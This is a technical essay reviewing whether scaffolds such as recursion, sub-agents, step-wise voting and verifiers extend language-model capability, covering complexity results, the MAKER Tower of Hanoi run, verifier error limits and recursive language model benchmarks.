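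A summariser can run indefinitely, because each summary is shorter than the text it replaces. But everything the system remembers has to fit in S tokens, which is what solving a problem with memory S means. Recursion to a fixed depth has the same power, because it keeps only a fixed number of texts of length S. Yang and colleagues prove that no method of managing a single context can do better. An orchestrator whose sub-agents cannot start their own sub-agents uses fixed-depth recursion, so by this measure it can solve only the problems that a plain loop with compaction can.

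Deep recursion gets around the memory limit because the paused texts together can be exponentially larger than any one of them. Suppose the model has to work out what a simple computer will have in memory cell i after t steps. That depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours held one step earlier, so the model calls itself on three smaller questions. Each of those leads to three more, until the questions reach step 0, where the answers are in the input. Each question has to include only the input and the numbers i and t, which take about 20 bits each if the computation lasts a million steps.

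In this example, the stack of paused texts is a million deep, and the number of calls is around 3 to the power of a million. Saving each answer for reuse would leave at most about a trillion different questions to answer, but the basic recursive model has no way to store answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction may need exponential depth and that repeated calls may increase the total number of tokens.

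Unlike the reachability theorem, the advantage of deep recursion over ordinary generation does not depend on a conjecture, because P is provably smaller than EXPTIME. But the comparison holds context size equal and lets total computation differ without limit. If both systems may write only polynomially many tokens in total, both stay within P, because a computer can produce each token in polynomial time. Under an equal-compute baseline, deep recursion therefore does not reach the larger class of problems that the table suggests. It still saves context, which can matter a great deal when the context window is the bottleneck.

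The theorems also require the context to be at least as long as the input. Recursion doesn't help a model read a document longer than its context window unless the model also has a tool that fetches the relevant parts.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on more elaborate scaffolds, which add planners, raters, reviewers and several different models. If each running part holds at most L tokens, and the tools and models are not themselves too powerful, such a system can solve nothing that takes more than exponential time in L. This is because there are only exponentially many different texts of length L, and therefore only exponentially many different subtasks. The simple call-and-return model already reaches that limit, so the extra roles may make a system faster or more accurate, but they do not enlarge the class of problems it can solve.

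### External memory

This limit assumes that a tool always gives the same answer to the same question, which isn't true of a disk, because its contents change. A deterministic model with bounded input and no storage can be in only finitely many states, however large it is. Adding storage that the system can read and write without limit lets it run any program.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model can be used to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, left its weights unchanged, and used prompts to make it act as the machine's control unit. The machine has 15 internal states and two symbols, so the model had to respond correctly in only 30 situations.

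This result makes computability a poor test of whether layering adds anything. A plain loop with a shell and a file system already has external memory, so in principle it can solve any problem a computer can solve. Adding a planner or a team of sub-agents cannot extend that set of problems, but it can change how often the system succeeds and how much it costs to run.

### Whether the program does the work

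In the reachability theorem, the model only looks up one entry in a table, so one line of ordinary code could replace the model, and the system would work just as well and probably run faster. A table with 30 rows could also replace Schuurmans's model. A critic can fairly object that these results prove that search programs and Turing machines are powerful, which nobody doubted, and that the language model contributes nothing essential.

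I think the objection succeeds against any claim that the model itself becomes more capable, because the division of labour is the same as in the calculator example. It is less damaging to claims about whole systems. In real use, each call might have the model judge whether one line of a proof follows from another, or whether an edit would break a program. No programmer could write down a table of the answers. Both parts are necessary, because a search program that couldn't answer such questions would be useless, and the model may be unable to keep track of thousands of answers in one call.

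Systems also differ in who composes the calls. In breadth-first search, a programmer chose the algorithm and the order of the calls. In the recursive model, the language model's output determines when to start a subtask and what to ask, while the software only stores and restores texts. With a shell, the model can write a short breadth-first search program and run it, so the algorithm comes from the model and the computer only executes it. The theorem shows no advantage over this plain-loop baseline, which can reproduce the designed scaffold's search itself.

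### From worst cases to real models

A theorem about a complexity class covers inputs of every size, including the hardest, but it doesn't determine how well a model does on the inputs people actually have. Fortnow argues similarly in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if software works well "on the problems we actually care about".

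Reachability illustrates this. In a random graph with 1,000 vertices, where each possible edge has a 10% chance of existing, any two vertices have about ten two-step routes between them on average, and the chance of there being none is below 1 in 10,000. A model that always answered yes when asked whether one vertex can be reached from another would be right more than 99.99% of the time without searching. The theorem guarantees only that a student fails on some graphs, and those may be rare, sparse graphs with long routes.

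Another weakness of the result is that it applies to a fixed model as graphs grow without bound, so it may never matter at practical sizes. A transformer can decide reachability if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, because it can combine single edges into two-step routes, those into four-step routes, and so on. For 1,000 vertices, ten doublings are enough. The table for such a graph has a million entries, about as many as GPT-6 Astra's context window could hold at one token per entry. If each doubling takes a few layers, a model with several dozen layers might in principle handle any graph that fits in its window.

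Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads its whole chain of reasoning with one that sees only the current subtask. It proves that the first can imitate the second with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters, so isolating subtasks adds almost nothing to what a model can represent.

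It adds little to learning either, as long as the test examples resemble the training examples. If a correct rule takes k bits to describe, and a learner picks the shortest rule that fits m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.7%. If reading the whole text doubles the length of the rule, the bound rises only to 1.4%.

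But the shortest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. Suppose that in every training example the result of some inner step equals the final answer. A model given the whole text can learn to copy that result, which is simpler than doing the calculation and just as accurate in training, but fails on problems where the two differ. A model given only the current subtask cannot learn this shortcut, because the result it would copy is not in its context. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on complete texts from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subtasks alone. In their experiments, ordinary reasoning failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive version stayed accurate. This is a better argument for sub-agents than the one from EXPTIME, since it applies to tasks of ordinary size. However, it concerns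 models trained to work recursively, and a scaffold around a model with fixed weights may not bring the same benefit.

The reachability and recursion theorems also assume that every call returns the right answer. In the six-vertex graph, one wrong "no" about the edge from b to c would have ended the search after the second round and made t appear unreachable.

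## Theory and demonstration: reliable systems from unreliable calls

Calls to a model sometimes fail, and over a long task the failures compound. If each of s steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, a task of 1,023 steps succeeds about 3 times in 100,000. For an even chance of success, the error rate per step would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%.

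Real tasks can be easier or harder than this. An agent that breaks a program can often see a failing test and repair the damage. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster at a few key points in the reasoning. If so, compounding one error rate over every token overstates the decline in reliability. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Deleting the history reduced this effect in models without extended reasoning, while prompting models to verify their answers did not fully remove it.

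### Voting on every step

A scaffold can make a step more reliable by requesting it several times and counting the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each small step, the scaffold keeps sending the same prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Take the simplest case, in which each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Suppose the right answer wins by j + k votes to j. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer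 wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that all s steps are right. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
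| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

This works only if each call handles a small step. If one call handled 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each, only about 1 response in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and it would take a very long time to get several correct responses that agree.

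### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, had made the puzzle a well-known test of language models. The models it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens per response, handled five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number rose. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a forum essay critical of the study, points out that supplying the algorithm didn't seem to help.

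MAKER used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, with k = 3. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the scaffold copied into the next prompt.

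This took at least three calls per step, or more than three million in total. The shortest response in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the run probably generated over 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating how much the whole run would cost with each candidate, based on its error rate and price per call. They calculated that gpt-4.1-mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they tried, including o3-mini, which made fewer errors per step.

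The scaffold discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Responses longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Few responses were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it had more effect on the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Without the filter, there were many more of these steps than chance would produce, and voting is most likely to fail on them.

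The finished solution contained no errors. One move took 18 votes to decide, because some responses read a list of disks from the wrong end and would have put disk 13 on a stack with disk 2 on top. These responses gave the resulting position in two different forms, which split their votes between two answers, and the right move eventually won.

The result depends on three conditions. First, people defined the steps and put the strategy in the prompt, although models given no strategy most often suggested the same one. Second, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one on every step. If the right answer had a 40% chance on one step and a single rival had 60%, voting until one answer led by three would pick the right one only 23% of the time, and a lead of four only 16%. One such step among the million would limit the whole run's chance of success to no more than that. Third,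 repeated calls to the model must not share the same errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

In another version, model calls proposed how to split a problem and further calls voted on the proposals. This version reached 95% accuracy on multiplying two six-digit numbers once there were enough votes. This is some evidence that people don't need to define every step, but multiplication is unusually easy to split into steps.

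### Whether a single agent could do it

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with quantum advantage, and say a single-agent system cannot solve the problem. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes a result "that no single-agent model can" achieve.

The single agent they mean writes out the entire solution in one call, without tools. Even at one token per move, a million moves would be about eight times as long as the longest response GPT-6 Astra can produce. Splitting the work into single-move calls without voting would not be enough either. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, only about one attempt in 10^456 would be free of errors, so using MAKER's three million calls for repeated attempts would almost certainly fail. Among systems without tools, then, how the calls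 were organised made a real difference at equal compute.

An agent with a shell can solve the puzzle much more easily by writing a short program that prints the moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, did this for the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. Such a program works equally well for 20 disks, and a model in a plain loop could write and run it using less than a hundred-thousandth of MAKER's tokens. The strategy in MAKER's prompt is already nearly a program. The claim that no single agent could match the result is therefore false for agents with ordinary tools.

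Meyerson and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that code can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to study whether a system of model calls can stay reliable over very many steps. The puzzle is reasonable for that purpose, but the result supports a smaller claim, that voting can make a fairly reliable step almost perfect if the votes fail independently. The method would be most valuable on long tasks whose steps need judgement that nobody can write as code. Such tasks bring two difficulties that the Hanoi run did not test: votes are harder to count because two correct answers rarely match word for word, and errors are more likely to be shared.

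### Errors that votes share

Voting removes errors that vary from one response to the next, but not a misconception that most responses share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly on a tenth of the questions, voting will still get about a tenth of all the questions wrong, however many votes the system collects. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a similar theory to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and used it to predict losses on questions outside the fitting data.

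A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If the errors of N votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 3.3. The study tried to lower the correlation by giving the attempts different reasoning strategies, such as working backwards, and found that this did not help.

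Some measured correlations are much higher. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual voters would vote, and five runs agreed for more than 99% of the voters. The errors for the worst-represented group were statistically the same with five runs as with one. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

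Mixing models can still help if they solve different problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system of Nemotron models that scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On a development set of 30 problems, 128 proof attempts per problem from one trained version earned 135 of 210 possible points from a jury of other models. Another 128 attempts from the same version raised the total to 139. Adding 64 attempts from a differently trained version instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159.

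### Repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier

Voting works only when the right answer is common. When it is rare, a system can instead have a verifier pick one of many attempts. Coverage is the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.02, a hundred attempts give 87% coverage.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Per attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is 0.02, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Only 0.02/0.069, or 29%, of accepted answers are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted answer. If r and w are the two chances just calculated, it succeeds with probability

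r/(r + w) × (1 − (1 − r − w)^N).

The chance that the system returns a correct answer is 15% after ten attempts, 26% after thirty and 29% after a hundred. Further attempts barely raise it, but a verifier that accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 5% would raise the limit to 67%.

The limit was outlined in two papers from 2024. *Large Language Monkeys* showed how far repeated sampling could raise coverage and reported that software tests sometimes pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* showed that false acceptances cap accuracy.

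Coverage is often lower than the simple formula predicts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives only an upper bound when problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage in ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The measured success rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With far more attempts, coverage reached 98%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. Bay and Yearick explain that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, extra attempts make it more likely to win.

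*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of making a verifier less accurate. A model with about a billion parameters answered each school mathematics question 32 times, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the verifier's verdicts.

| How the system chose among 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
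| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

At a 10% error rate the verifier was slightly better than a vote, and at 30% it was much worse. Random flips are probably easier to handle than real verifier errors, because asking again can cancel them out. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of mathematics answers and found that at least six accepted a third of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges shared fewer errors, and the extra calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

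A verifier may also become less reliable when the model improves. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes. Iyengar found a similar pattern for verifiers that give scores, but raising the pass mark for the stronger model removed it. A fixed test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so a suite that worked well with an older model may pass too many wrong programs from a newer one.

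A verifier can also be too strict. One verifier for software patches reduced the success rate of an agent with one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit. Rejecting correct work matters less when a system has many attempts. The Nemotron olympiad system kept rejected proofs in a pool for further work but ended its search once it accepted one. It therefore accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions of the model, gave it full marks. On a sample of 300 proofs chosen to include many difficult cases, this rule rejected 81% of the correct proofs but accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgements would have accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs.

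Even with unanimous grades, one of the 25 proofs the system accepted was wrong. It relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Both versions had given it full marks eight times, and so did a third version that checked it later. A formal proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, which is one reason long mathematical projects use such checkers.

### Models that check their own work

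The simplest way to verify an answer is to ask the model that wrote it, but early results were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that many reported successes came from unfair comparisons. Some experiments, for example, had used the correct answers to decide when the model should revise.

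More recent models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers, with no tools or hints. The largest gains were on a logic task in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

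On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored lower as a result. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, revision helped more where answers were easier to check. Revision also requires a certain level of ability from the model. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models failed to improve their answers even with an oracle's help.

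Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with the models' first answers, a one-call baseline. They did not test whether a second independent attempt, or a vote among several, would have improved the answers as much with the same number of tokens. On the logic task, ordinary code could check every condition perfectly, so a plain loop with a shell would not have to rely on the model's judgement.

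## Experiments: the same model with and without a scaffold

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 on a task that involved listing pairs of users from a 32,000-token text. The same model scored up to 76.0 in a scaffold that let it write programs to process the text and call language models from inside those programs. This is one of the clearest cases of a fixed model failing alone and succeeding in a scaffold.

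### How a recursive language model works

Normally the whole prompt goes into the model's context window. In a recursive language model, the scaffold stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the text, the scaffold runs the code, and the next call receives a shortened version of the printed output. Variables stay in the session between calls. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or names a variable that contains one.

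The code can also use a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. A few lines can therefore make hundreds of calls on different slices of the text, without the main model having to write out each request. For the task with pairs of users, the code might look roughly like this:

```
labels = []
for batch in groups_of_100(questions):
    labels += ask_model("Label each question by type:", batch)
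matching = users_with_label(labels, "abbreviation")
answer = all_pairs(matching)
```

At recursion depth 0 the model can write code but not make sub-calls. At depth 1 the sub-calls go to an ordinary model, and at depths 2 and 3 they can start further recursive language models with their own sessions. In the GPT-5 experiments, the sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so the system used two models, though the added one was weaker.

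Zhang first described the method in a blog post in October 2025. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has since made it a major focus of its research.

### Code, recursion and the context limit

Zhang and colleagues used four main tasks. In OOLONG, the text is a long list of trivia questions, each with a date and a user number. The answer to each trivia question belongs to one of six types, such as a place or a number, and the model must infer these types to answer a question about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model gets the same kind of list but must find every pair of users who meet some condition. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers require facts from several of 1,000 documents.

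| GPT-5 set-up | OOLONG-Pairs | OOLONG | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of input | 32,000 | 131,000 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million |
| Number of questions | 20 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Model alone | 0.1 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Code agent with sub-calls, text in the context window | 28.4 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Recursive, depth 0 (code only) | 43.9 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 88.0 |
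| Recursive, depth 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 |

The OOLONG-Pairs scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of pairs the system listed that are correct with the share of all correct pairs that it listed.

On BrowseComp+, nearly all the gain came from getting around the context limit. The documents do not fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the model alone scored zero. Letting it run code without sub-calls raised the score to 88.0, and one level of recursion added only 3.3 points. In one run, the question involved a festival named after a fish stew. GPT-5 guessed likely dishes and place names, searched 8.3 million tokens for them, and found the right article, at a total cost of 8 cents. The coding agent OpenCode scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file, so recursion had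 no advantage over a plain loop on this task.

The rise from 0.1 to 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs is probably due mostly to the length of the answer. The context limit can't explain it, because the text would fit in GPT-5's window eight times over. In one published run, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. At eight tokens a pair, the answer would be about 68,000 tokens long, twice the length of the text. A short program can print such a list in a fraction of a second, much as it can print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

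Sub-calls added another 14.1 points at depth 1. They help because the labels depend on what each question means, and without sub-calls the code has to rely on keywords. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 added 18.0 more points, but with only 20 questions this is weak evidence for deeper recursion.

The value of recursion is clearer on OOLONG, although the gain is smaller. Code alone lowered the score from 44.0 to 36.0, and adding sub-calls raised it to 56.0. The net gain of 12 points equals about six of the 50 questions.

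The code agent that scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs could also make sub-calls, but the input text was in its context window. The instructions for this type of agent required it to type any data it processed into the code. It was therefore a poor plain-loop baseline, and its gap from the recursive system mostly reflects where the scaffold stored the text. OpenCode, which had the text in a file, is a fairer baseline, and it scored only 4.8. One possible reason is that it had to write out its final answer, while a recursive language model can return a variable. If so, a small change to the plain loop might recover much of the difference.

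The result holds up against an equal-compute baseline, at least when compute is measured by cost. On OOLONG-Pairs, a single GPT-5 call cost $0.16 on average, compared with $0.33 for the system at depth 1 and $0.39 at depth 3. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1, so one or two more attempts would not have come close to the system's 58.0. However, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning, so a longer single run might have done somewhat better.

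People also supplied some of the structure through the system prompt, which contains worked examples of splitting a text and combining the results. Such examples greatly improved OOLONG scores even when they were unrelated to the task.

### What happened when others tried it

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the four tasks, leaving out OOLONG-Pairs, with the same two main models, GPT-5 and the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. The table shows how scores changed in each study when the system went from code alone to code with one level of recursion.

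| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 → 48.0 | 39.1 → 45.7 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 → 62.0 | 65.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 → 56.0 | 53.8 → 59.8 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | 88.0 → 91.3 | 89.7 → 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp+ | 46.0 → 44.7 | 36.3 → 37.1 |

Recursion helped on OOLONG in both studies and with both models. On the other two tasks, every effect changed direction between the studies, which suggests that most of these differences are noise. The OOLONG gain for GPT-5 shrank from 20 points to 2.5 because code alone did much better in the second study. Recursion therefore seems to help when a system has to interpret nearly every line of a text, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

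Alizadeh and colleagues also found that recursive language models often did worse than the model alone on texts under 131,000 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-5 consistently did better as a recursive language model than alone on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

As an alternative to recursion, Alizadeh and colleagues ran the code-only system eight times in parallel. They kept the runs that gave the most common answer and chose among these by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5, this method scored 60.7 on OOLONG, against 53.0 for a single recursive run. It took a similar amount of time but presumably used many more tokens, so the comparison does not show that repeated attempts are a better use of the same compute.

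Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other open-weight models on 20 questions per task.

| Set-up | DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | Kimi K2, OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | Kimi K2, hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 86.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth 1 | 42.1 | 60.0 | 85 | 90 |
| Depth 2 | 33.7 | 55.0 | 70 | 90 |

The hidden-phrase task involves finding one item in a long unrelated text. A scaffold could only add ways to fail here. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds without the scaffold to 344.5 seconds with it at depth 2. When asked in one run to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

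Wang describes DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG as unlocking complex reasoning, but also notes that in a run where the model alone scored zero, it had found the answers and written long explanations instead of using the required format. A clearer prompt or a more forgiving scorer might have made up much of the difference, which makes this an elicitation gap rather than a new capability.

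Kimi K2 did much better without the scaffold, though Wang's OOLONG texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length used in the original experiment. The evidence against a second level of recursion is also weak, because in a single run of 20 questions, a five-point difference is one question. In the original experiments, going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0 but raised its BrowseComp+ score from 44.7 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's slightly worse average at greater depths to errors in its code, which sub-calls can repeat.

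Results also depend on how the scaffold is implemented. In *minRLM* (Lumelsky, 2026), an independent developer's benchmark of 13 tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 69.5% alone and 69.7% in the original recursive scaffold. Lumelsky's own version of the scaffold reached 72.7% and used far fewer tokens than the original.

### LongCoT and the effect of tips

Recursive language models can also split up a long piece of reasoning. LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark by Motwani and colleagues, consists of problems with connected parts. Models can solve the parts separately but often fail the whole problem. Motwani and colleagues found that a recursive scaffold mostly made results worse, and concluded that it was poorly suited to problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways.

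The day after the benchmark came out, Raymond Weitekamp ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a different implementation and raised its score on the easier 500-problem version from 13.0% to 45.4%. Zhang and Khattab then tried GPT-5.2, as they report in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. Their first run improved the overall score but scored very low in mathematics and computer science. The model often tried to solve a part by brute force until its time ran out, and it rarely checked the answers from its sub-calls.

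Zhang and Khattab had Claude Code read the records of these runs overnight and write tips for the next attempt. The tips were to map how the parts depend on one another, delegate each part, and check each answer before using it.

| Set-up | Logic | Chess | Chemistry | Computer science | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 53.6 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with similar tips | 19.1 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 28.6 |
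| Recursive | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| Recursive, with tips | 99.0 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 65.6 |

The second row is a control. Tips lowered the overall score of the model alone, even though Zhang and Khattab spent more effort revising that prompt than the one for the recursive system, so tips by themselves don't explain the improvement. The last row also weakens the claim that the design can't handle connected problems.

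But about four fifths of the improvement over GPT-5.2 alone came from logic and chess, where a program can do much of the solving. Motwani and colleagues had already warned that access to code inflates scores in these two subjects. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 with tips did better alone than in the scaffold. The experiment had no plain-loop baseline, in which GPT-5.2 could write and run code but not make sub-calls, so it is unclear how much recursion contributed.

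Claude Code also wrote the tips after analyzing failures on the same benchmark that Zhang and Khattab then used for the final score. The tips were identical for every problem and contained no solutions, but they described how the benchmark's problems were structured. The score might be lower on a new set of problems, and part of it is due to another model's analysis.

### One small model in three roles

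Long texts and puzzles favour code. AppWorld tests agents on more ordinary digital tasks, using nine simulated applications. The agent has to log in, read the documentation for each function and keep track of what it has done. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) used AppWorld to test Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card.

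The baseline was already a ReAct-style loop, so the experiment compared the scaffold with a plain loop, not a single call. The scaffold used the same weights in three roles. One call summarised long histories while keeping passwords and other essential details, a second proposed the next piece of code, and a third corrected that code. The third call received the relevant documentation and the last result, but not the conversation, so that it would not repeat the agent's earlier mistakes.

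At full numerical precision, the success rate rose with the scaffold from 5.4% (9 of 168 tasks) to 8.9% (15 tasks). With a compressed version of the model, which left room for a longer context, it rose from 3.0% (5 tasks) to 5.9% (10 tasks). The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases. All 15 tasks that the scaffolded model solved at full precision were in the easiest of three groups, and neither version of the scaffolded model solved any in the hardest.

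With the compressed model, the agent's function-calling errors fell from 29 to 15, which fits the corrector's purpose. Planning errors rose from 43 to 54, probably because some runs got past their early mistakes and failed later. On hard tasks, the corrector sometimes invented placeholder login details because it had no access to the real ones. The scaffold seems to have fixed clerical mistakes without improving the model's planning.

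Each step could take three calls where the baseline took one, and McClendon and colleagues did not test repeated attempts with the same compute. They cite another study in which the same model, without added memory, averaged 14.97% over four attempts per task. They attribute the difference from their 5.4% to the use of several attempts, but averaging attempts does not raise the expected success rate. Some other part of the set-up, such as sampling settings or context length, must have made a difference. Since a simpler set-up elsewhere did better than the three-role system, the doubling is poor evidence of a new capability.

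### Are current models badly managed?

*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these. It argues that existing models are already good enough for the next leap in capability, and that the main obstacle is how people combine calls to them. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) had earlier called current models "severely underutilized" and predicted that the language models of the near future would be what people now call scaffolds.

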